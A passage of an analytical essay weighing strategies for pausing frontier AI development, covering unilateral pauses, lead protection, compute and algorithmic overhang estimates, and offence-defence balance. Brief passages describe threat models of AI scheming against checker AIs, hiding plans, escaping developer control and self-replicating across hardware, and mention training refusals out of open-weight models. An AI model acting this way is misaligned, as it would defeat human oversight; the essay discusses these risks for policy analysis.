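The lead in step 3 might be six months for one company or two months for a pair. Alexander would save this time for the end because researchers could then use nearly superintelligent AI systems to help with alignment. He calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if a global pause isn't achievable.

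Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dismiss. Alexander gives only a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a good pause in time, so by his estimate the fallback will probably matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of the essay, thinks this is its best point. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that the world can prepare for both plans without each person or group having to prepare for both.

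Step 5 is much more open to doubt. Mowshowitz thinks most of the actions Alexander assigns to one plan or the other help both, though not equally. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C. He expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, but admits it is unclear whether they would help or hurt.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Alexander had once made a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where he mocked people who take any proposal for a pause to mean that America should pause while China races ahead.

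Irving is the chief scientist of Resolution, a new AI safety organisation, and has worked at several AI laboratories and at the UK's AI Security Institute. He is not especially pessimistic about alignment. In a debate in August, which gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. So someone can want a company to stop first without believing that alignment is close to hopeless.

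*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a frontier developer announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. The developer moves the people who did that work to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

The company also decides for itself what counts as pausing. It can define a pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits every laboratory. It then works with other companies and countries to tighten the definition over time.

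This meets much of step 5. The company loses part of its lead, its alignment team grows, and its products keep bringing in money.

Irving also disputes that conditional pledges are easier to ask of companies than an immediate pause. Under a pledge, a company has to work out what its rivals are doing and how they would react, then make a very expensive decision on that basis. The evidence is ambiguous, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. To pause immediately, a company needs to know only what its own staff are working on.

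Some of the ambiguity returns when the company has to judge whether others have followed. A fixed date would help. For example, training could resume after three months unless named rivals had announced their own stop. Even then, managers eager to resume might decide too quickly that a rival's partial slowdown didn't count.

A rough calculation illustrates the value of the time limit. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and each month of lead spent on alignment at the end would remove 2 points of risk. During a pause, the staff it moves to alignment would remove half a point a month using today's models. A month's pause that nobody follows would therefore leave risk 1.5 points higher than if the company had saved that month for the end. If others did follow, the joint slowdown would remove 20 points.

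| What the company does | Points of risk added if nobody follows | Chance of others following that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for one month | 1.5 | 7% |
| Pauses for three months | 4.5 | 18% |
| Pauses for six months, using up its lead | 9 | 31% |
| Stops for good and its staff leave | 12 | 38% |

The figure in the last row would be higher if it included any extra danger from a more careless developer winning. All the inputs are invented, but someone who put the chance of others following at 20% could support Irving's three-month pause and still agree with Alexander about SURA as he defines it. A longer pause may also be more persuasive than a short one, in which case the chance of success would not be the same in every row.

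The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who sides with Alexander, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a pause until alignment is solved would never end, because nobody will ever know for certain that it is solved. People would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and could never prove that the checkers weren't scheming too. Decker concludes that people who call for such a pause are really calling for a permanent stop.

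That is a problem for a pause that requires proof, but not for one that ends on a set date or when rivals fail to join. The objection also assumes that people would insist on certainty. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, sees little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

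### Whether stopping persuades anyone

Stopping is a stronger signal than a promise because a company that only wanted to look responsible would be reluctant to give up months of its lead.

Whether a similar rival would also stop may depend on which of the two games the companies are in. In the assurance game, the rival stops if it can see that the other company has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, it keeps racing because it does better by pulling ahead.

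Irving's time limit could change the second result. If the paused company will resume unless the rival joins, the rival can race alone for only a few months before both are racing again and losing 30 points each instead of 10. That gives the rival a reason to join, as long as it can't gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. A permanent stop gives it no such reason. In theory, then, a temporary pause might persuade more rivals to join than a permanent one, and less would be lost if it failed.

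There is more evidence about individuals who quit than about companies that stop. By paddo's figures, Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention, which the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and planned to explain why later. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away.

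Mowshowitz thinks quitting a major laboratory and raising the alarm obviously works. It clearly gets attention, but its effect on the speed of AI development is much harder to establish, because Pachocki had called for restraint two days before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the staff letter had come earlier in the summer. Amodei proposed outside evaluators and coordination that week, and no company stopped. Unlike a corporate pause, a resignation gives competitors no new opportunity to pull ahead, but it also doesn't show them whether the company itself would slow down.

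Attention could also backfire. Decker compares some critics of AI to an army that asks for a ceasefire only to regroup. If companies think their critics would oppose AI however safe it was, they will treat every warning as a tactic. He thinks people who treat refusing to work at an AI company as a test of decency are throwing away their chance to persuade one. Grace thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous, and that some of the people around her are wrong to see public opinion as a wild force that might do anything. They could both be right, because Decker is talking mainly about persuading companies, while Grace wants to reach the general public, whose support matters more for a government ban.

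This disagreement can be partly tested. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run is a small test of whether rivals respond. If OpenAI or Google delayed comparable runs and cited Anthropic's decision as a reason, that would support Irving's view. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence against it, because Anthropic is continuing its other research and never said it would resume sooner if nobody joined. For a real test, a company would need to announce a full pause, when it would end, and what it would count as others following.

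### How fast a lead disappears

Decker's main reason for protecting the lead is that safety costs money. Companies can make a catastrophe less likely by monitoring models more closely during training and delaying when something looks risky, but only a company with a lead and some market power can afford this. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks.

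He also thinks it is too early for a pause. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. New models take so much computing power to train that a program can't improve itself enough in a few hours to take over the world. An AI that cared about its own survival would need robots to keep its hardware running, and those don't exist yet. It would also have to hide its plans from other AI systems for a long time. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless.

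The point about robots applies only to an AI that wants to survive. Decker names two other threats that don't require robots, though he considers both unlikely: a hack that convinces the great powers they are at war, and people using AI to make biological weapons. Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments to AI companies, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

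His timetable also weakens his case for protecting the lead. If the danger is at least three years away, a company that lost three months now would have plenty of time to recover them. Losing the lead matters most to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but that person also has the most reason to want a pause.

Mowshowitz objects that developers who keep advancing capabilities use up time that everyone needs. Suppose that by racing for the next two years, the careful companies extend their lead from three months to six, but also bring dangerous AI forward by six months. They gain three months for alignment work at the end and lose six months in which people could have done alignment research, built verification tools or negotiated a treaty. This is worthwhile only if a month at the end is worth more than two earlier ones. Alexander has a reason to think it could be, since researchers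 would have much better AI to help them, but nobody has shown how large that advantage is.

Stopping alone also loses much more if only one careful company is ahead. If two careful companies share a lead and one of them stops, the other still has it. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-month pause by one of them could put another American company in front. Whether this damages Plan C depends on whether that company would also use its lead for alignment. Alexander's plan needs a list of companies that would, and people who agree on the size of every lead could still disagree about which companies belong on it.

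The speed at which rivals catch up is the easiest part of the dispute to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer of 2026, and researchers could compare how far ahead of its rivals each company was before and after. The comparison would be imperfect because the interruptions were short, Anthropic's covered only some of its training, and companies keep their strongest models secret. Evaluators embedded at several companies could measure this more accurately if the companies let them share their findings with each other.

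### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Mowshowitz thinks that if you find you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious response is to stop, and anyone who carries on needs an exceptionally good reason. He isn't a deontologist (someone who judges actions by moral rules and not only by their consequences), but he thinks building such a thing looks evil by deontological standards.

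A rule like this can change someone's preferred speed without changing their forecasts. Ben puts the total risk at the current speed at 23%, and the careful developer's system accounts for 14 points of that (0.7 × 20%). He expects the slowdown to raise the total to 25.5% but reduce the careful developer's share to 4.5 points. If the careful developer stopped for good and the rival built the system alone, the total would be 30% and the careful developer's share would be zero. Someone who wants the lowest total risk should therefore tell the company to keep going, while someone who thinks a company is responsible above all for the catastrophes it causes itself should tell it to stop.

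Someone who allows exceptions, as Mowshowitz does, still has to say how good the reason must be. Ben's 2.5 points might not be enough to justify building something with a 20% chance of killing everyone, but lowering the total from 90% to 10% might be.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related objection to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares the plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly jingoistic. He thinks the two are completely different in tone but nearly identical in practice. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it before the others do.

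Plan C calls for racing now and a joint pause later. Until the critical moment, an outsider can't distinguish a company following Plan C from one that simply wants to win.

Buterin also uses one of Alexander's own essays to argue against Plan C. In the 2010s, Alexander wrote that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric too, because any group convinced of its own virtue could follow the same reasoning, and then they would all race. He suspects that in most conflicts both sides have good grounds to think they are right. He holds these views with only medium confidence.

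*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander says he favours bargaining too. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange it. But when a bargain fails, he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He also wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or good people to leave Twitter to the bad ones.

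Ben Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, arguing that a worse country is already doing so. He asks whether, after stopping the worse group, you should reward the other one or stop it too. His simplest case is a company that worked on AI safety and is now switching to building a doomsday device, because its staff are more upstanding than its competitors'.

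Pace's cases share an important feature with superintelligence, which is that the better group could itself cause the disaster. Ukraine can win its war without causing the disaster it is fighting to prevent, and a country can leave its nuclear weapons unused for decades. A company following Plan C intends to release its system, which Alexander agrees might escape control. But in the Mexican and nuclear cases, someone has already stopped the worse group, while Alexander asks what the better group should do when nobody can. Pace's doomsday company case does raise that question, and people's answers will probably depend on how much safer they think the more upstanding staff would make the device.

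No experiment could show whether taking part in AI development is wrong in itself. But people can say how large a reduction in total risk would justify taking part, and their answers would show whether they disagree about morality or only about forecasts.

### Whether people inside have influence

Plan C asks a company to stop racing when it has the most to lose by stopping, so someone inside has to make sure it does. If the employees who worry most about AI have all resigned by then, those who remain may not want to do this, and a careful company could become careless. This is probably the best reason for Alexander's advice to stay.

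This argument is stronger against mass departures than against a single one. Suppose a company has 500 capabilities researchers and its speed is proportional to their number. If one leaves, the company falls behind by less than a day over a year. If 100 leave, it falls behind by about ten weeks, which is more than the two-month joint lead in one of Alexander's examples. One person could reasonably decide that going public was worth losing a day of the lead, even if they would regret everyone else doing the same.

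A company can also change the people who join it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on an online forum, describes people who sincerely want to help humanity and try to build superintelligence safely before anyone else does. They often share a community with people who chose that work for status and justified it afterwards. According to the post, conformity makes the sincere ones reluctant to support a halt too, for example by signing a public statement. The post calls its account oversimplified, and it explains how people might change without giving data showing that they do. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar criticism of the effective altruism movement as a whole, which he thinks is too entangled with AI developers and too willing to let AI take charge of the future.

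Coxon's case can support either side. In three years at two companies he didn't get the change of course he wanted, and within days of his leaving, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly agreed with him. But agreeing required little of Amodei, and Anthropic kept building. Outsiders also can't tell what the colleagues who called Coxon's thread "broadly accurate" have achieved by staying.

Benton is leaving Anthropic but staying in the field, at METR, which evaluates frontier developers' systems from outside. He believes competition pushes every one of these developers to spend too little on safety, and thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's safety team loses a member, but a global pause and Plan C both need people who can check what companies are doing, so his departure doesn't fit neatly into Alexander's choice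 between them.

Outsiders could learn more about how much influence safety staff have inside AI companies. Companies could publish how often safety staff asked for a delay, how often they got one and how long it lasted. Embedded evaluators could confirm the figures, and former employees could dispute them. A company that rarely grants a two-week delay today is unlikely to give up a six-month lead later, when far more is at stake. Granting short delays often is weaker evidence that a company would give up such a lead, because a short delay sacrifices little. By the time a company faced the decision that Plan C depends on, it would be too late for employees who had stayed because they expected to influence that decision to choose differently.

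## Whether a pause stores up a faster jump later

Irving's pause lasts a few months unless others join it. A pause that everyone joined could last for years, and Ben, who objected only because of the careless rival, should welcome it. Some people who take the risk seriously would still oppose it, because they expect the progress held back by the pause to arrive all at once when it ends, leaving less time to check each new model than if nobody had paused.

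This stored-up progress is called an overhang. A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up unused during a pause. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for three years. Chip makers keep designing better chips and building more of them, so when the cap ends, a company can start a far larger run than any before. An algorithmic overhang is a buildup of better training methods, which researchers keep finding in experiments below the cap and then apply together in the first big run afterwards.

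People who raise the problem may be making any of three claims:

- A pause would do net harm, because the jump would be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced.
- A pause would help less than it seems to, because a three-year pause might delay dangerous AI by only one or two years.
- A pause needs careful design, so that it doesn't end in a jump.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, argues that people often don't say whether they think overhang makes a pause harmful on net or only less helpful. Only net harm is a reason to reject pauses altogether. Someone who thinks a pause would still help, but less, might want a longer one.

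AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists four questions that decide how much the problem matters:

- After a pause, does progress resume at its old rate, or catch up to where it would have been?
- Does the restriction end suddenly, or do developers evade it, or does it loosen gradually?
- How much does AI progress speed up further AI progress?
- How bad is progress that comes late and then fast?

Whether progress catches up after a pause also affects how much a company loses by pausing alone. A company that stops for six months ends up six months further back if progress resumes at its old rate, but soon regains its place if progress catches up. So unless a rival could do something irreversible in the meantime, one can't easily argue both that a careful company would permanently lose its lead by pausing and that a pause would store up a jump equal to all the progress missed. AI Impacts thinks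 the truth is somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where.

### How large the jump could be

Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods get 1.5 times as much out of that computing power. A worldwide ban stops larger training runs for three years. When it ends, companies spend as much on a training run as before. The first new run has 1.4³, or 2.7, times the computing power of a run before the ban, and its methods are 1.5³, or 3.4, times as efficient. "Effective compute", which counts both computing power and how well developers use it, therefore jumps by a factor of about 9.

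Without the ban, companies would also have spent more every year. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, runs would have been 4³, or 64, times larger by the same date. The 64 leaves out better methods, which the 9 includes. Adding them gives a factor of 216 without the ban, compared with 9 with it.

Suppose, as a rough rule, that each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability. Effective compute normally grows sixfold a year in this example, so a ninefold jump equals about 1.2 years of normal progress. The three-year ban would have delayed AI by about 1.8 years, and the other 1.2 years of progress would have arrived in a single training run.

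The result depends heavily on assuming constant spending. If training compute grows fourfold a year while chips improve 1.4 times, spending must be growing about 2.9 times a year. If investors keep that money ready and release it all when the ban ends, the jump in the first run is larger by another factor of about 23. That brings it to 216 times, and progress fully catches up to where it would have been without the ban.

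Current growth rates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November), training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, and training costs are rising 3.5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast methods are improving. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8x improvement a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4x a year, and a study based on the prices of open models found about 3x.

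The table shows the results of a three-year ban at Epoch AI's rates, with methods improving threefold a year unless another figure is given. Without the ban, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold over three years.

| What continues during the ban | Jump when it ends | Normal progress it equals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: chips, methods and budgets all stand still | None | None |
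| Chips get cheaper | 3.3 times | 5 months |
| Chips get cheaper and methods improve 1.5 times a year | 11 times | 11 months |
| Chips get cheaper and methods improve at the full rate | 89 times | 1.7 years |
| The same, and training budgets catch up at once | About 3,800 times | 3 years |

The last figure is slightly above 3,375 because Epoch AI estimates each rate separately.

Methods matter much more here than in the first example. At constant spending, they account for a factor of 27 in the 89-fold jump, and cheaper chips for a factor of 3.3. If methods actually improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the jump is about 75-fold, and if they improve by a factor of 4, it is about 212-fold. A ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict research therefore leaves most of this jump in place, while limits on both chips and research could nearly remove it.

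A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* reached a much larger figure, about 32,000 times. They assumed that for three years chips and methods would each improve fourfold a year, a factor of 64 apiece, and that budgets would double every year, a factor of 8. Epoch AI's rate for chips gives a factor of 3.3 instead of 64, which cuts the total to about 1,700. That is still a huge jump, but nearly all of it comes from better methods and bigger budgets, and a pause might slow both.

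The essay argues that during a pause, companies would have less reason to invest in chips, factories, research and the tools for very large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. AI Impacts adds that AI products bring in revenue, attract talent and speed up research, so holding back better models would reduce all three. It also thinks a huge training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

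Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model progress in methods as partly a result of investment in compute. If they are right, methods wouldn't keep improving threefold a year while companies bought no new hardware. But a cap on only the largest runs might leave plenty of hardware for smaller experiments. Another commenter on the essay expected such a cap to leave about 90% of the overhang problem, and thought it was the only realistic kind of pause.

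### How quickly the hardware could arrive

Releasing money at once doesn't produce data centres at once. Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait for computing power at different scales:

| What the developer has to do | Rough investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
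| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Budgets that had fallen three years behind would have to rise about 43 times to catch up, which would add more than a year and a half. At the time of that analysis, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power. Forty-three times that would be over $600 billion, well into the range that requires new chip factories. If a pause stopped construction as well as training, catching up fully would take years.

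A data centre typically takes one to two years to build, but xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI also thinks political will and huge upfront spending could shorten the waits.

A more serious problem is that developers can move existing chips from other work to training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if developers' total computing power grew more slowly. That would allow a 5- to 25-fold jump in training compute without new building.

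Companies would probably keep adding hardware during a pause on training, because their customers need it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year and the same share went to training after the pause, hardware would contribute a factor of about 18 to the jump instead of 3.3. Including better methods, the total jump would be about 475 times, or 2.3 years of normal progress, and none of it would have to wait for construction.

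Some evidence on this comes from September, when the chief executives called for a slowdown. Chip shares fell, but Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, quoted several investment analysts who expected demand to hold up. Billy Leung of Global X Management said a slower research cycle wouldn't change spending on chips, power and infrastructure, and could help companies earn money from what they already had. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, similarly describes laboratories that must pay for research while securing infrastructure for fast-growing demand. The analysts' predictions were about a mild slowdown, and a long ban might frighten investors much more.

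A sudden jump is physically possible after a pause that covers only training, but much harder after one that also stops new data centres.

### When the jump would do more harm than the pause does good

Whether a pause does net harm to safety research depends on how much the years it adds are worth compared with the years it later skips. In the 89-fold case, researchers gain three years with models at the level where the pause began, then lose about 1.7 years of work with steadily more capable models. The pause does net harm only if a skipped year would have been worth at least 1.8 times as much as an added one. If progress catches up completely, the pause does net harm if a skipped year is worth more than an added one. In the 3.3-fold case, a skipped year would have to be worth almost seven times as much.

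Skipped years may well be worth more, for the same reason that Alexander wants careful companies to save their lead for the end. AI Impacts adds that by then people would have a clearer idea of what powerful models look like. But the jump skips the capability levels just above the point where the pause began. If the pause starts early, those levels may be harmless and researchers may learn little from them, but if it starts late, the jump might skip the most informative models or produce a dangerous model before anyone has seen a weaker version.

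*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who expect to learn most from the last models before superintelligence often expect that stage to last only a year or two, even without a pause. If developers took about as long to use up an overhang, the pause would not shorten the time for learning. The essay expresses doubt that anyone could use one up within months. The 475-fold case suggests that developers might, because most of the hardware would already be running.

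*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a precise version of the disagreement. It covers the same 18 months of development as Gan's model of racing companies, but with a single developer. Using an AI model carries some risk each month, and the risk is higher for more capable models. Each gain in capability also carries some risk, because nobody yet knows the new AI model's properties.

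Gan first assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Even then, by Gan's figures, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%. Computing power quadruples during the pause, so the developer then progresses faster and finishes only about 5 months later than it would have without the pause. This faster progress is the jump that critics fear, but it lowers the risk because the developer spends fewer months at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because a more dangerous model is in use during the wait.

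This result assumes that a gain in capability is equally dangerous however fast it comes. People who fear an overhang usually think a rapid gain is worse, because developers miss warnings they would have caught at a slower pace. Gan accepts that if they are right, faster catch-up could add risk. Two people could agree on the 75% and on the size of the jump but disagree about a pause because only one thinks speed itself is dangerous.

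### Pauses in other technologies

At the end of 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for overhangs, cases where something outside a technology stopped its progress while an important input kept improving, and where fast growth followed. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress.

The one example he found was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because the war diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even then, the record didn't quite catch up to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

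Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses followed by fast growth, but technical problems within each field caused the pauses. Heninger also looked at alcohol after Prohibition but found no usable data on production costs. He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

He suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and it reduces demand for the inputs, which then improve more slowly. The first reason also supports the opposite fear, that a pause would never end.

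A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that while progress in many technologies depends on research that a ban would stop, progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. The land speed record supports this objection, because the aircraft industry would have improved jet engines even if nobody had ever raced a car. Heninger thought AI was too large a part of the chip market for computing power to keep getting cheaper in the same way during a pause. But if customers keep using existing models, their demand could still drive improvements in chips, as the aircraft industry did for jet engines.

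Other readers proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted battleships between the world wars, as an example. Aircraft kept improving under the treaty, and by one count the American navy grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found the data unreliable, and the war explains most of the growth anyway.

The World Wide Web is another possible example. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the web spread fast because homes and offices already had computers and many had modems. This suggests that a technology can spread quickly when its ingredients are already in place. But no ban had been holding the web back, so the example doesn't show that those ingredients would build up during a ban.

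Heninger's search is a reason not to assume that a jump follows every pause. But it can't rule out a jump for AI, because very few technologies have gone through a deliberate pause that later ended.

### Opposite policies from the same fear

Suppose two people both put the risk from AI at 20% and expect an 89-fold jump after a ban on training. One concludes that developers should keep building steadily, so that no overhang forms. The other wants to restrict chips and research as well as training. They see the same danger in the jump but disagree about whether anyone could enforce the wider restriction and whether its benefits would outweigh its harms.

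Some commenters on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* preferred limits on advanced chips to limits on training. One argued that if a large chip factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as they could with software. They also thought current language models were near their limits and wanted society to use them fully as a defence against more dangerous AI. Another commenter worried that a pause on large language models would push researchers towards designs that are harder to understand and control.

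Restricting chips may also help a pause last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six. Inspectors then have less time to catch a cheat, and inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost more. In Gan's example, both countries still gain from the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32, which is still short of the five-year pause in the AI 2040 plan, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's figures are illustrative, but they show that an overhang can undermine a pause even if the pause has no end date.

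Limits on research would reduce the algorithmic overhang. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends limiting the computing power that companies spend on their own research rather than banning new data centres or pausing training for six months, and thinks those two measures would have significant downsides.

The size of a later jump also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts advises anyone who sets a ceiling on training runs to plan for what comes after it. It suggests raising the ceiling gradually or auditing training runs for safety, rather than lifting the ceiling all at once. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for a pause would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The project treats this as a stopgap because it acknowledges that companies could prepare training data in advance and that engineers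 would keep making models cheaper to run. Under one of its longer-term rules, at least 70% of computing power would serve customers and at least 25% would go to published safety research. Companies could still use the rest to advance capabilities, so less progress would be stored up for when the rule ended.

### Altman's argument and his chips

Sam Altman made the best-known argument for building steadily in a February 2023 OpenAI post about its plans for AGI. He wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower transition to more powerful systems "due to less of a compute overhang". If human-level AI arrives while chips are scarce and expensive, developers can run only a few copies and must wait for more hardware to improve them. If it arrives later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, developers could very quickly run many copies and improve them. Altman thought a slower transition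 would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that this would create the abundance he had warned about. The article said he was unlikely to raise anything close to that sum, but that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. Its author later put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion.

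The best reply is that an overhang consists of unused capacity. If developers use every new chip as soon as it is made, they meet each new level of capability as it comes, and no overhang builds up. On this view, Altman could want many more chips without contradicting himself, as long as OpenAI used them. The title of the Second Thoughts article suggests that AI companies were short of computing power by 2026, which fits the reply.

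But this defends a different argument from the one Altman made in 2023, which relied on chips being scarce when human-level AI arrived. A vast building programme makes chips less scarce whether or not they are busy. Busy chips can also be reassigned. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that once a training run ends, its hardware can run large numbers of copies of the new model. An AI that occupied much of the world's computing power might also discover far more efficient methods, and all the hardware already in use could then run thousands of faster AIs.

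Critics call Altman's argument an excuse and say his rush to build hardware showed that it was hollow. He may instead have changed his mind, or decided that other benefits of more chips outweighed the danger. Either way, the argument could still be true, because his later conduct is only evidence of how much weight he gave it. Someone else could hold it consistently by opposing both a pause on training and a rapid expansion of chip production.

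## Misuse and the balance between attack and defence

Most of the calculations so far cover only the risk that AI escapes its developers' control. But people can also use AI that works as intended to attack others. This risk is U, the misuse term in the sum of losses for each speed, and it can change which speed someone prefers, whatever they think about alignment. Ana expects a slowdown to cut misalignment risk by 3.5 points. She would oppose it if she thought it would also add 5 points of misuse risk by leaving hospitals and power grids less prepared for attacks. Ben expects the slowdown to add 2.5 points of misalignment risk, but he would accept it if the extra time for defenders removed 3 points of misuse risk.

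Solving alignment wouldn't eliminate the risk of misuse. A company can train a model to refuse to help attackers, and better alignment methods make the refusals more reliable. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is about whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe it informally as how easy it is to carry out attacks compared with defending against them. Each kind of conflict has its own balance, so the same AI model could favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. One of their measures is

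balance = defender's investment ÷ the smallest investment with which an attacker reaches a given level of success

A higher figure means that attacking is easier. If a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million to succeed, the balance is 1/3. This ratio may change when both sides spend more, though some older definitions assume that it stays the same. If the attacker needs $50 million to beat a defender who spends $10 million, the balance has fallen to 1/5, which favours the defender.

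In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. As long as defenders can cover only part of what they have to protect, extra investment helps attackers find the gaps, but few gaps remain once defenders can cover nearly everything. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because an army can go round it, so extending the wall along the whole border much more than doubles its value.

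Suppose a software program has 100 serious flaws, and better AI helps an attacker and a defender each find a larger share of them. They search independently, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
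| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Suppose attackers and defenders both use AI to look for flaws in a program. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, and further improvements in AI make the program safer. If defenders fix only half of what they find, better AI keeps helping the attacker. So two people could agree about how good AI will become at finding flaws but disagree about how fast to build it, because only one of them expects defenders to keep up with repairs.

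Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is sceptical that AI will shift the balance much, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend over centuries of enormous technological change. One reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept countries from using them since 1945. That fear may not restrain a small group that nobody can identify.

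### Software and biology

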